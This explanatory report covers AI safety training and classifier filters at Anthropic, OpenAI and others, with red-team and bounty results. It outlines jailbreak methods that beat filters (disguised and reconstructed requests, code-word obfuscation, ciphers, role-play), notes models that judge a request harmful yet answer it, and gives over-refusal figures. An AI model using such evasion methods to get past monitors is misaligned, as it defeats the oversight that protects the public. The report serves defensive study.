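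OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model now answers a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses a user who says they intend to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

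The controlled experiment is the best evidence for the method, because it compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The main gain was in helpfulness, where reviewers rated the safe-completion model's answer higher in 53% of the pairs and lower in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader found the two models equally safe and the safe-completion model more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale.

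Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. On the biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking was also a newer and more capable model, and the results from the controlled pair suggest that safe completions don't explain all of the improvement. The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the results are weak evidence about determined attackers.

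### What providers disclose

Meta's method is one of the oldest described here and among the best documented. Meta published the threshold in its switching rule, the strength of the penalty and the size of its datasets. OpenAI released code for rule-based rewards, but with a simplified example policy. For safe completions, it published the formula but not the policy that defines s, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a violation.

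Anthropic's account of Claude's safeguards gives no formula, weights or data for its reward models. Yuan and colleagues describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training as favouring answers that are both within policy and more helpful, without explicitly optimising a combined score. That would be a looser version of the combined-score approach.

The companies' current methods are harder to determine. OpenAI's 2026 statement that ChatGPT discusses violence while leaving out operational detail sounds like safe completion. The company also credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to manipulation, so the GPT-5 formula may be out of date. Published research is moving in the same general direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the refusal but tries to make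 it more constructive.

### Why trained refusals fail

All these methods change how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, but none is designed to remove what the model knows. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also discourages large changes of any kind. That is why jailbreaking GPT-5.6 with its filters off barely reduced its hacking ability. Further fine-tuning can also bring out such abilities.

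Models may also refuse harmful prompts without reasoning about the harm. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) studied small open-weight models, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones and, in reasoning tasks, true answers from false ones. They then disabled the components in the early layers that had been most informative about reasoning. Accuracy on the reasoning task fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while accuracy on the safety task stayed close to 100%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models reject harmful prompts by recognising surface patterns, without working out why the prompts are harmful. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it, but they report that ordinary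 benchmarks also supported their conclusion.

Earlier studies found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. This is plausible, because an answer that opens with an apology will nearly always go on to refuse. During training, a model can therefore get most of the reward by changing its opening. If an unusual prompt leads the model to open differently, safety training may have very little effect on the rest of the answer.

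The multilingual study by Huang and colleagues shows how much the form of a request can matter. They asked the same forbidden questions plainly and inside an elaborate disguise, in English and in Chinese, and recorded how often each attempt obtained harmful content:

| Model | English, plain | English, disguised | Chinese, plain | Chinese, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 32.2% | 6.6% | 38.5% |
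| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% | 69.1% | 15.3% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.7% | 79.1% | 15.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 0% | 79.7% | 1.3% | 89.3% |

Qwen-Max refused almost all the harmful questions when they were asked plainly but answered most of them when they were disguised. A developer who tested only the plain questions would have thought the model very safe. The difference between Chinese and English is smaller and less consistent than Huang and colleagues' summary suggests. Under the full disguise, three of the models failed more often in Chinese, but Gemini failed slightly more often in English. Removing one element of the disguise unexpectedly raised GPT-4o's failure rate in Chinese from 38.5% to 55.9%. All four models are now old, and the exact rates matter less than the size of the gaps.

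Training a model on more refusals, in more forms, tends to make it refuse harmless requests too. When Mu and colleagues first trained on human safety labels, the model scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The data had too few examples of a refusal ranked below a helpful answer, so the reward model had not learned that a refusal could be wrong. After they fixed the data, the model still refused about 15% of harmless prompts. When they changed the proportion of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, unsafe answers fell as needless refusals rose, or the reverse.

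Reasoning partly solves this problem. A model that works out what a request amounts to, whatever its wording or language, should apply a policy more consistently than one that matches patterns. OpenAI makes this case for deliberative alignment and says that the training generalises well to unfamiliar situations. Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled test by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter base model on different data. On average, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time after training on ordinary safety examples, 28.5% after training on step-by-step reasoning without safety data, and 7.6% after training on reasoning about safety. The success rate of attacks in various languages fell even further, from 50.3% with ordinary safety examples to 7.8% with reasoning about safety, and the model's general usefulness hardly changed.

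The reasoning evidently has to be about safety to help. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, but it did much worse than GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' tests. Even when a model reasons about safety, its answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning. In about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, either the reasoning was sound and the answer was not, or the reverse. Some of these models reasoned correctly that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway. Much larger reasoning models can fail too, as SecureBio found when it tested an early variant of GPT-6 Astra.

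## Constitutional classifiers: filters that read the answer as it is written

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about the filters it runs around its models, including the training formulas, the computation they require and the number of times people broke them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reworked it to use far less computation. Both teams worked mostly or entirely at Anthropic, so the company built the filters, ran most of the tests and decided what counted as a failure.

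### A list of what to block and what to allow

The "constitution" is a list of topics in plain language. In the version for chemical weapons, one half covers obtaining, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled agents. The other half lists harmless topics such as common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

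The harmless half of the training data matters because a filter trained only on forbidden material could learn to flag any mention of chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that leaving it out also made the filter worse at stopping attacks. This is presumably because a filter that confuses harmless chemistry with forbidden chemistry needs a more lenient threshold to keep false positives down.

To turn the list into training data, Anthropic first has a helpful-only model write requests on every topic and answer them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Further models translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks also invents new ones. Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and answers collected from contractors. More training data, more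 kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers generally improved the results. Poor examples could make them worse, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each invented attack obtains a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

Anthropic changes what the filter blocks by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a recent case. The company had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while work on the filter continued. It then rewrote the list with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The new filter still blocks professional work in areas such as virology, along with some requests that are very likely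 harmless. The revision took several weeks, most of which probably went on deciding what to block and checking the result, since Anthropic has retrained a classifier against new jailbreaks in under an hour.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The 2025 system had two filters, both fine-tuned language models. The input filter classified the user's whole prompt before the model answered. It was also trained on prompts that try to set up a code with the model, because nobody could recognise a coded answer as harmful without knowing the code.

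The output filter read only the answer. It produced a new score after every token, and the service stopped the answer if a score exceeded the threshold.

Training such a filter is awkward because each example has only one label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The filter has to estimate that label from whatever part of the answer exists so far. Sharma and colleagues trained it to reduce

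L = λ · L(next token) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where pₜ is the estimated probability, after token t, that the complete answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most. The next-token term, with its weight λ, keeps the filter practising ordinary language modelling, which helps prevent it from fitting the labels too narrowly.

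pₜ can be either the score at token t or the highest score so far. The highest score better matches how the service works, because one high score is enough to stop the answer for good. But if only the highest score counts, the filter learns from only one token in each answer, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues started with the score at each token and moved gradually to the highest score so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

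A streaming filter can also stop an answer too late, after the customer has seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues cut 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts at the point where the output filter would have stopped them. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, the part that a customer would already have seen was harmful. During one red-teaming exercise, a software error delivered up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The result at first looked like a universal jailbreak, although the filter had worked correctly.

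### How many attacks the first filters stopped

In the best-known test, about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone, and 4.4% of the time when Anthropic added the two filters. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that training had let through.

Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that obtained harmful answers from a helpful-only model, and many used the most effective techniques then known, so the 86% does not mean that most jailbreaks worked on Claude. They also used jailbreak data to choose the filters' thresholds, which may have made the result look somewhat better, though the test included techniques that the training data did not.

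They ran a second comparison on a sample of prompts that people had written in a bounty programme:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers had often changed the meaning of the questions when rewording them. Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the filters stopped about 27 of every 28 that remained. This is good evidence that the two layers' failures overlap only partly. It is weaker evidence of training's general value, because the attackers wrote these prompts to beat both training and filters. Training may well do better against people who try less hard.

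The bounty programme ran for two months, with 183 active participants trying to find a single jailbreak that worked on ten questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The strongest submissions mostly asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. The researchers thought these attackers had exploited the grading more than they had beaten the filters.

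But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. That is too many refusals for a commercial product, and a filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version that refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through even fewer of the recorded attacks, although nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version.

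Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons ran for a week in February 2025. The company counts 339 participants who got past at least the first question, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. For five days nobody got past all eight questions. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

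Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not change the filters during the week. Even so, a jailbreak that had worked on seven questions did not immediately work on the eighth. According to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, everyone who answered the last question needed at least three more hours to do it. "Universal" jailbreaks may therefore still need substantial adjustment for each new question.

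Someone who gets only partial answers might still make progress. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues imagined a scientific process as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model's full advice and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful attacker, they gave the guarded model a 60% chance of supplying full advice and a 40% chance of supplying partial advice. On average, a step then succeeds with probability

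0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over ten steps, the filters cut the chance of completing the process from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰), and the ratio between the two grows with every further step. But this calculation assumes no second attempts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could recover from some errors by asking more questions. If someone could notice each failed step and retry it once with the same odds, the chances would be about 98% without the filters and 58% with them. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how easily an amateur can tell that something has gone wrong.

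### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues ran the version from the 86% test on 5,000 real conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, as expected from a filter for chemical weapons.

The filters also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate was based on average prompt and answer lengths and Anthropic's own prices, and it assumed that the output filter would read each finished answer once instead of following it token by token. The prototype's classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. The improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which helped keep the cost down.

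When Anthropic first put the filters into regular service, in May 2025, it used smaller classifiers than those in the public challenge and aimed for fewer false positives. It warned that the deployed system might be less robust as a result. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 biology prompts disguised with known jailbreak techniques, but known techniques are the easiest to train against.

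### Reading the question and answer together

After further testing, Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that got past the pair of filters. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through a larger, innocent-looking text and have the model put it back together. Output obfuscation has the model disguise its answer, such as by using agreed substitutes for the important words. If the filters had to block bread recipes, for instance, a user could arrange for the model to call flour "sand" and yeast "paint". The output filter would then receive odd instructions about sand and paint. The input filter might catch the arrangement, but not if the user had broken it up and hidden it in a long document.

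Each filter checked only half of the exchange, either the request or the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, then reads new tokens in batches as the model writes, along with the whole conversation so far. This helps with reconstruction attacks because the scattered pieces usually come together once the model starts to answer. It helps with disguised answers because the classifier can tell from the conversation what the substitute words stand for.

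The change needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier, given the answer as well, already worked as an exchange classifier. In red-teaming, they counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained at least half of an unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the old pair and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours each to find, on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. (The attackers reported their own hours.)

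The difference is in the expected direction, but there were only 15 findings. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have this few of them about a quarter of the time by chance. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a fairly large model had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a small model can usually recognise this. In a cascade, a small classifier screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can be oversensitive because the second checks what it flags. If the first flags a chemistry student's homework by mistake, the second lets the answer continue without the student noticing.

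Cunningham and colleagues built the expensive classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used an internal model about a third of the size for the cheap one. About 10% of traffic went on to the expensive classifier. If it costs c to check one exchange with the expensive classifier, the average cost of the cascade is

c/3 + 0.10 × c ≈ 0.433c.

The first classifier uses less compute per run than the second, but it accounts for about 77% (0.333/0.433) of the total because it has to read everything. A better second classifier would hardly change the total, while reducing the compute used by the first would lower it a great deal.

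In practice, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. The newer, better-engineered second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, compared with the 2.3 predicted by the simple calculation.

The weakness of a cascade is that the second, more compute-intensive classifier checks only what the lightweight first one flags. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks, but that doesn't guarantee it will flag the same share of new ones. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

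### Reading the model's own activations

The obvious way to make the first check cheaper is to reuse the activations that the protected model has already computed, layer by layer, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. At token t, the probe computes

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b and pₜ = σ(zₜ),

where ψₜ holds the activations at that token, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ again turns a number into a probability. The unconverted score zₜ is called a logit.

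The probe worked best when it used every layer, and even then it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

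A simple probe is too excitable to use on a stream of text. One odd token can produce a very high score, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on the average logit over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose that 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 logits is −1.375, which gives about 20%. A consistently harmful passage would still score highly. A window of 16 tokens worked about best in tests, since shorter windows let through too many spikes and much longer ones blurred the signal. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software only has to store one number instead of the last 16.

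The probe's training examples also have just one label each, so Cunningham and colleagues had to solve the problem of unfinished answers again. Imagine two answers to the novelist from earlier sections that open with the same paragraph about a cold laboratory. One goes on to give working instructions and the other does not. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Their loss gives each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

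L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

This way of turning scores into weights that add up to 1 is called a softmax. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. For a small example, take an answer with only three positions, where the smoothed logits are −3, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. The loss depends on whether the answer really was harmful:

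| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.74 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.07 | 3.02 |

If the answer was harmful, the probe did well, because its score stayed low during the harmless opening and rose when the harm appeared. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the opening, while softmax weights hardly penalise it at all. If the answer was harmless, the high score at the end was a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate customer, and softmax weights make the penalty almost three times as large as equal weights would. This weighting suits a streaming filter, which can wait for more evidence but can't undo a stop. It also avoids the unstable training caused by learning only from the highest score, because it can spread the weight across several high-scoring positions.

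The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. It beat the cascade's lightweight classifier and nearly matched the heavier one, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the heavier classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two classifiers, because they tended to make mistakes on the same exchanges. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs, even though it was trained on similar data. Two safeguards seem less likely to fail together when they use different kinds of evidence.

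### How far to trust a probe

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its final output. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe they chose for further tests missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary language model instructed to look for such requests, missed 21%. These probes read only the user's prompt, so one that also follows the answer might do better.

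A linear probe that averaged its scores over a whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues had buried in very long prompts full of harmless computer code, which diluted the signal. Using the highest value of a running average instead cut the misses to about 2%, but the probe then flagged about 14% of harmless long prompts, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens creates many chances for one high score. A more elaborate probe that learns which tokens to focus on in each short stretch of text missed 3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

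Anthropic's probe also relies on a running average, but its training is quite different, so the 14% may not apply to it. However, Cunningham and colleagues cut their recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens when they tested the probe, so their results are weak evidence about very long conversations.

Kramár and colleagues support the case for cascades. In their version, the probe alone classifies cases where its score is very high or very low, and a language model classifies only the cases in between. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error on accuracy were wide, but the saving is far too large to be due to chance.

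A new version of a model may not always need a new probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in four model families, probes trained on a base model were about as accurate on two later models derived from it. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and on a new set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A probe with that fault could still be useful as the first check in a cascade, but it would be a poor choice for blocking answers on its own.

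### The combined system

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for regular use, a probe follows every exchange. When its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score combines their logits:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Suppose the service blocks scores above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65, and the service stops the answer, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. The probe's score therefore affects the final decision, whereas the lightweight classifier in the earlier cascade only selected exchanges for further checking.

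Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would mean about 500 refusals per million exchanges.

| System | Protected model | High-risk findings / attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
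| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On the table's compute scale, running the newer system's compute-intensive classifier on all traffic would use about 50, a third of the original exchange classifier's 150. Running it on only 5.5% of traffic would use about 2.75, and the reported figure is 3.5. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 needs to run, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 design.

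The drop in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the statistically insignificant increase in refusals in the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's later version of the separate filters refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The exchange classifier and the two-classifier cascade both refused less than the final system does. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure covers all flagged traffic, which presumably includes some harmful requests, so the rate of wrong refusals should be a little lower.

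Whether the final system is harder to break than the separate filters is uncertain. The rate of findings fell by nearly three-quarters, but it rests on a single finding, and one more would have doubled it. A simple exact test shows how much chance could explain. Attackers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and the final system received about 22.2% of the attempts. If both were equally vulnerable, each finding would have a 22.2% chance of falling on the final system, and the probability that it received no more than one would be

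0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

A result this favourable would therefore occur about 15% of the time even if nothing had improved. The test also assumes that attempts are independent, which is generous because one skilled person may send thousands of related prompts.

The conditions also changed between the tests. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions. They raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, which may have discouraged some people from reporting them. They also gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made the attackers more effective. Cunningham and colleagues argue that switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, because earlier work had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument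 is weaker for the final system, because its probe reads the protected model's activations.

The new design is probably more robust. It closes two known gaps and did well against both recorded attacks and live red-teaming. But the evidence that it reduces overhead is much stronger than the evidence that it improves protection.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made either the cascade or the final system answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could easily have been true of the final system, which had faced fewer attempts. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an automated attack that got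 92–100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models was answering. The test used only 25 requests, but with success rates that high, a larger sample would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

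## Filters at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI's first classifier detects subjects such as biology, and a slower model then applies a written policy to judge harm. Detecting a subject is easier than detecting harm, which is the task of the first classifier in Anthropic's cascade. Google, Microsoft and xAI also run filters, but some of the best-documented ones have little to do with weapons.

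### Filters the provider imposes and filters the customer sets

Some filters exist to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The provider writes the policy for these filters, sets their thresholds and runs them on everybody's traffic. Ordinary customers can't turn them off, though a vetted laboratory may get looser limits.

Other filters screen for ordinary unwanted content such as insults, pornography and gore. Customers usually configure these, because the right level of strictness depends on the product. For example, a publisher of crime fiction needs to allow violence that would be inappropriate in a homework app for ten-year-olds.

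OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service launched in 2022, belongs to this second group. A developer sends it text and receives a score for each of several categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Since 2024, a version built on GPT-4o has also accepted images. Developers choose whether to call the endpoint, and they have to write their own software to act on the scores because the endpoint does not block anything itself.

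Confusing the two kinds of filter leads people to underestimate or overestimate a model's defences. Someone who learns that developers can switch off Gemini's content filters may conclude that Google has no other defence against weapons requests. A company that sets its violence filter to the strictest level may think the filter also blocks help with biological weapons, but a dangerous laboratory protocol may contain no violent language.

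### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI documented its two-tier design in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as if it could. It ran the filter on all the agent's traffic.

The policy behind the filter sorts biological content into categories, of which OpenAI calls these the most important:

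- weaponisation, meaning help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders;
- high-risk dual use, meaning help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine;
- low-risk dual use, meaning general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do the laboratory work.

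A small, fast classifier checks only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model identifies which category, if any, the text belongs to, which determines whether the user may see it. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The tool calls matter because an agent could do something harmful on a website without writing anything harmful to its user.

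Checking the topic first helps against some jailbreaks. A fictional frame can make a weapons question look harmless, but the question is still recognisably about biology, so the small classifier can pass it to the reasoning model without detecting the jailbreak. The disadvantage is that many harmless questions, such as those about hay fever or houseplants, also go to the reasoning model for processing.

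OpenAI published recall and precision for each part. Recall is the share of relevant texts that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Component | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Texts resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier's low precision matters little to users. About a quarter of what it sends to the reasoning monitor is not about biology, and the monitor can let that through. The monitor's mistakes are more serious because they block legitimate answers. OpenAI accepted this to catch more of the dangerous ones.

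The 96% is a share of all biology questions, not just dangerous ones. Openly dangerous requests may be easier to recognise than the average biology question, and disguised ones are probably harder. The monitor's 83.8% comes from a set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, so the monitor should do better on ordinary traffic. But someone looking for new weaknesses could find attacks that work better than those jailbreaks.

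OpenAI also tested the model's training without the filter. On prompts written by experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates, the release candidate avoided an unsafe answer 87.9% of the time. If all these figures applied to the same attacks, and every part failed independently, the share getting through would be

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%.

That is only a reasonable first guess, because the three figures come from three different sets of material, and an attack that gets past the model is probably more sophisticated than average.

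### What red-teamers got past it

The 16 red-teamers with doctorates attacked an early version of the whole system. They made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk, so at least 94 of the submissions that the biologists considered unsafe did not. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The experts and the company evidently disagreed fairly often about what should count as unsafe, and OpenAI lists such grey areas among the remaining risks.

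UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, which began on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards. All seven worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI, a private tester, found only partial bypasses but warned that relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure.

OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent would help a beginner. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making dangerous biological agents, one with the usual internet resources and one with ChatGPT Agent as well. For the toxin abrin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. For anthrax, the average was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

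The statistical test was for an agent effect larger than 0.6 standard deviations. OpenAI describes the p-values, 0.95 and 0.99, as non-significant, but values this close to 1 are evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6 (testing in the opposite direction would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01). That is a stronger finding than non-significance, which often means only that the study was too small. A moderate benefit is still possible, particularly for abrin.

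The quizzes are weaker evidence about the filter itself, because OpenAI did not also run them with the filter off. The scores therefore can't show whether the filter withheld useful help or the agent had little to give in an hour. OpenAI also cites the experiment as evidence that people can't gain much by collecting individually harmless answers over many sessions. But in its threat model, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months, and a one-hour quiz is poor evidence of what someone could collect in that time.

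A user might also briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even if the monitor later blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI later extended this design from biology and chemistry to cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By July, with GPT-5.6, the same two-tier system scanned conversations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

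The main technical change in GPT-5.6 was that OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. Some can interrupt an answer in progress. Others work as topic classifiers alongside the older kind, and a flag from either kind sends the text to the reasoning monitor. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, have activation classifiers. Luna, the cheapest, has only the older topic classifiers and the monitor. OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August.

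The monitor is a specially trained reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight classifier that reads its policy each time it runs. It blocks some help that the model's own training permits. OpenAI's examples include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and, in cybersecurity, searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale. Access programmes relax some of these limits for vetted users, but OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous categories.

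For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the recall of the whole system on a new set of difficult cases:

| Area | Checking the prompt | Checking the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

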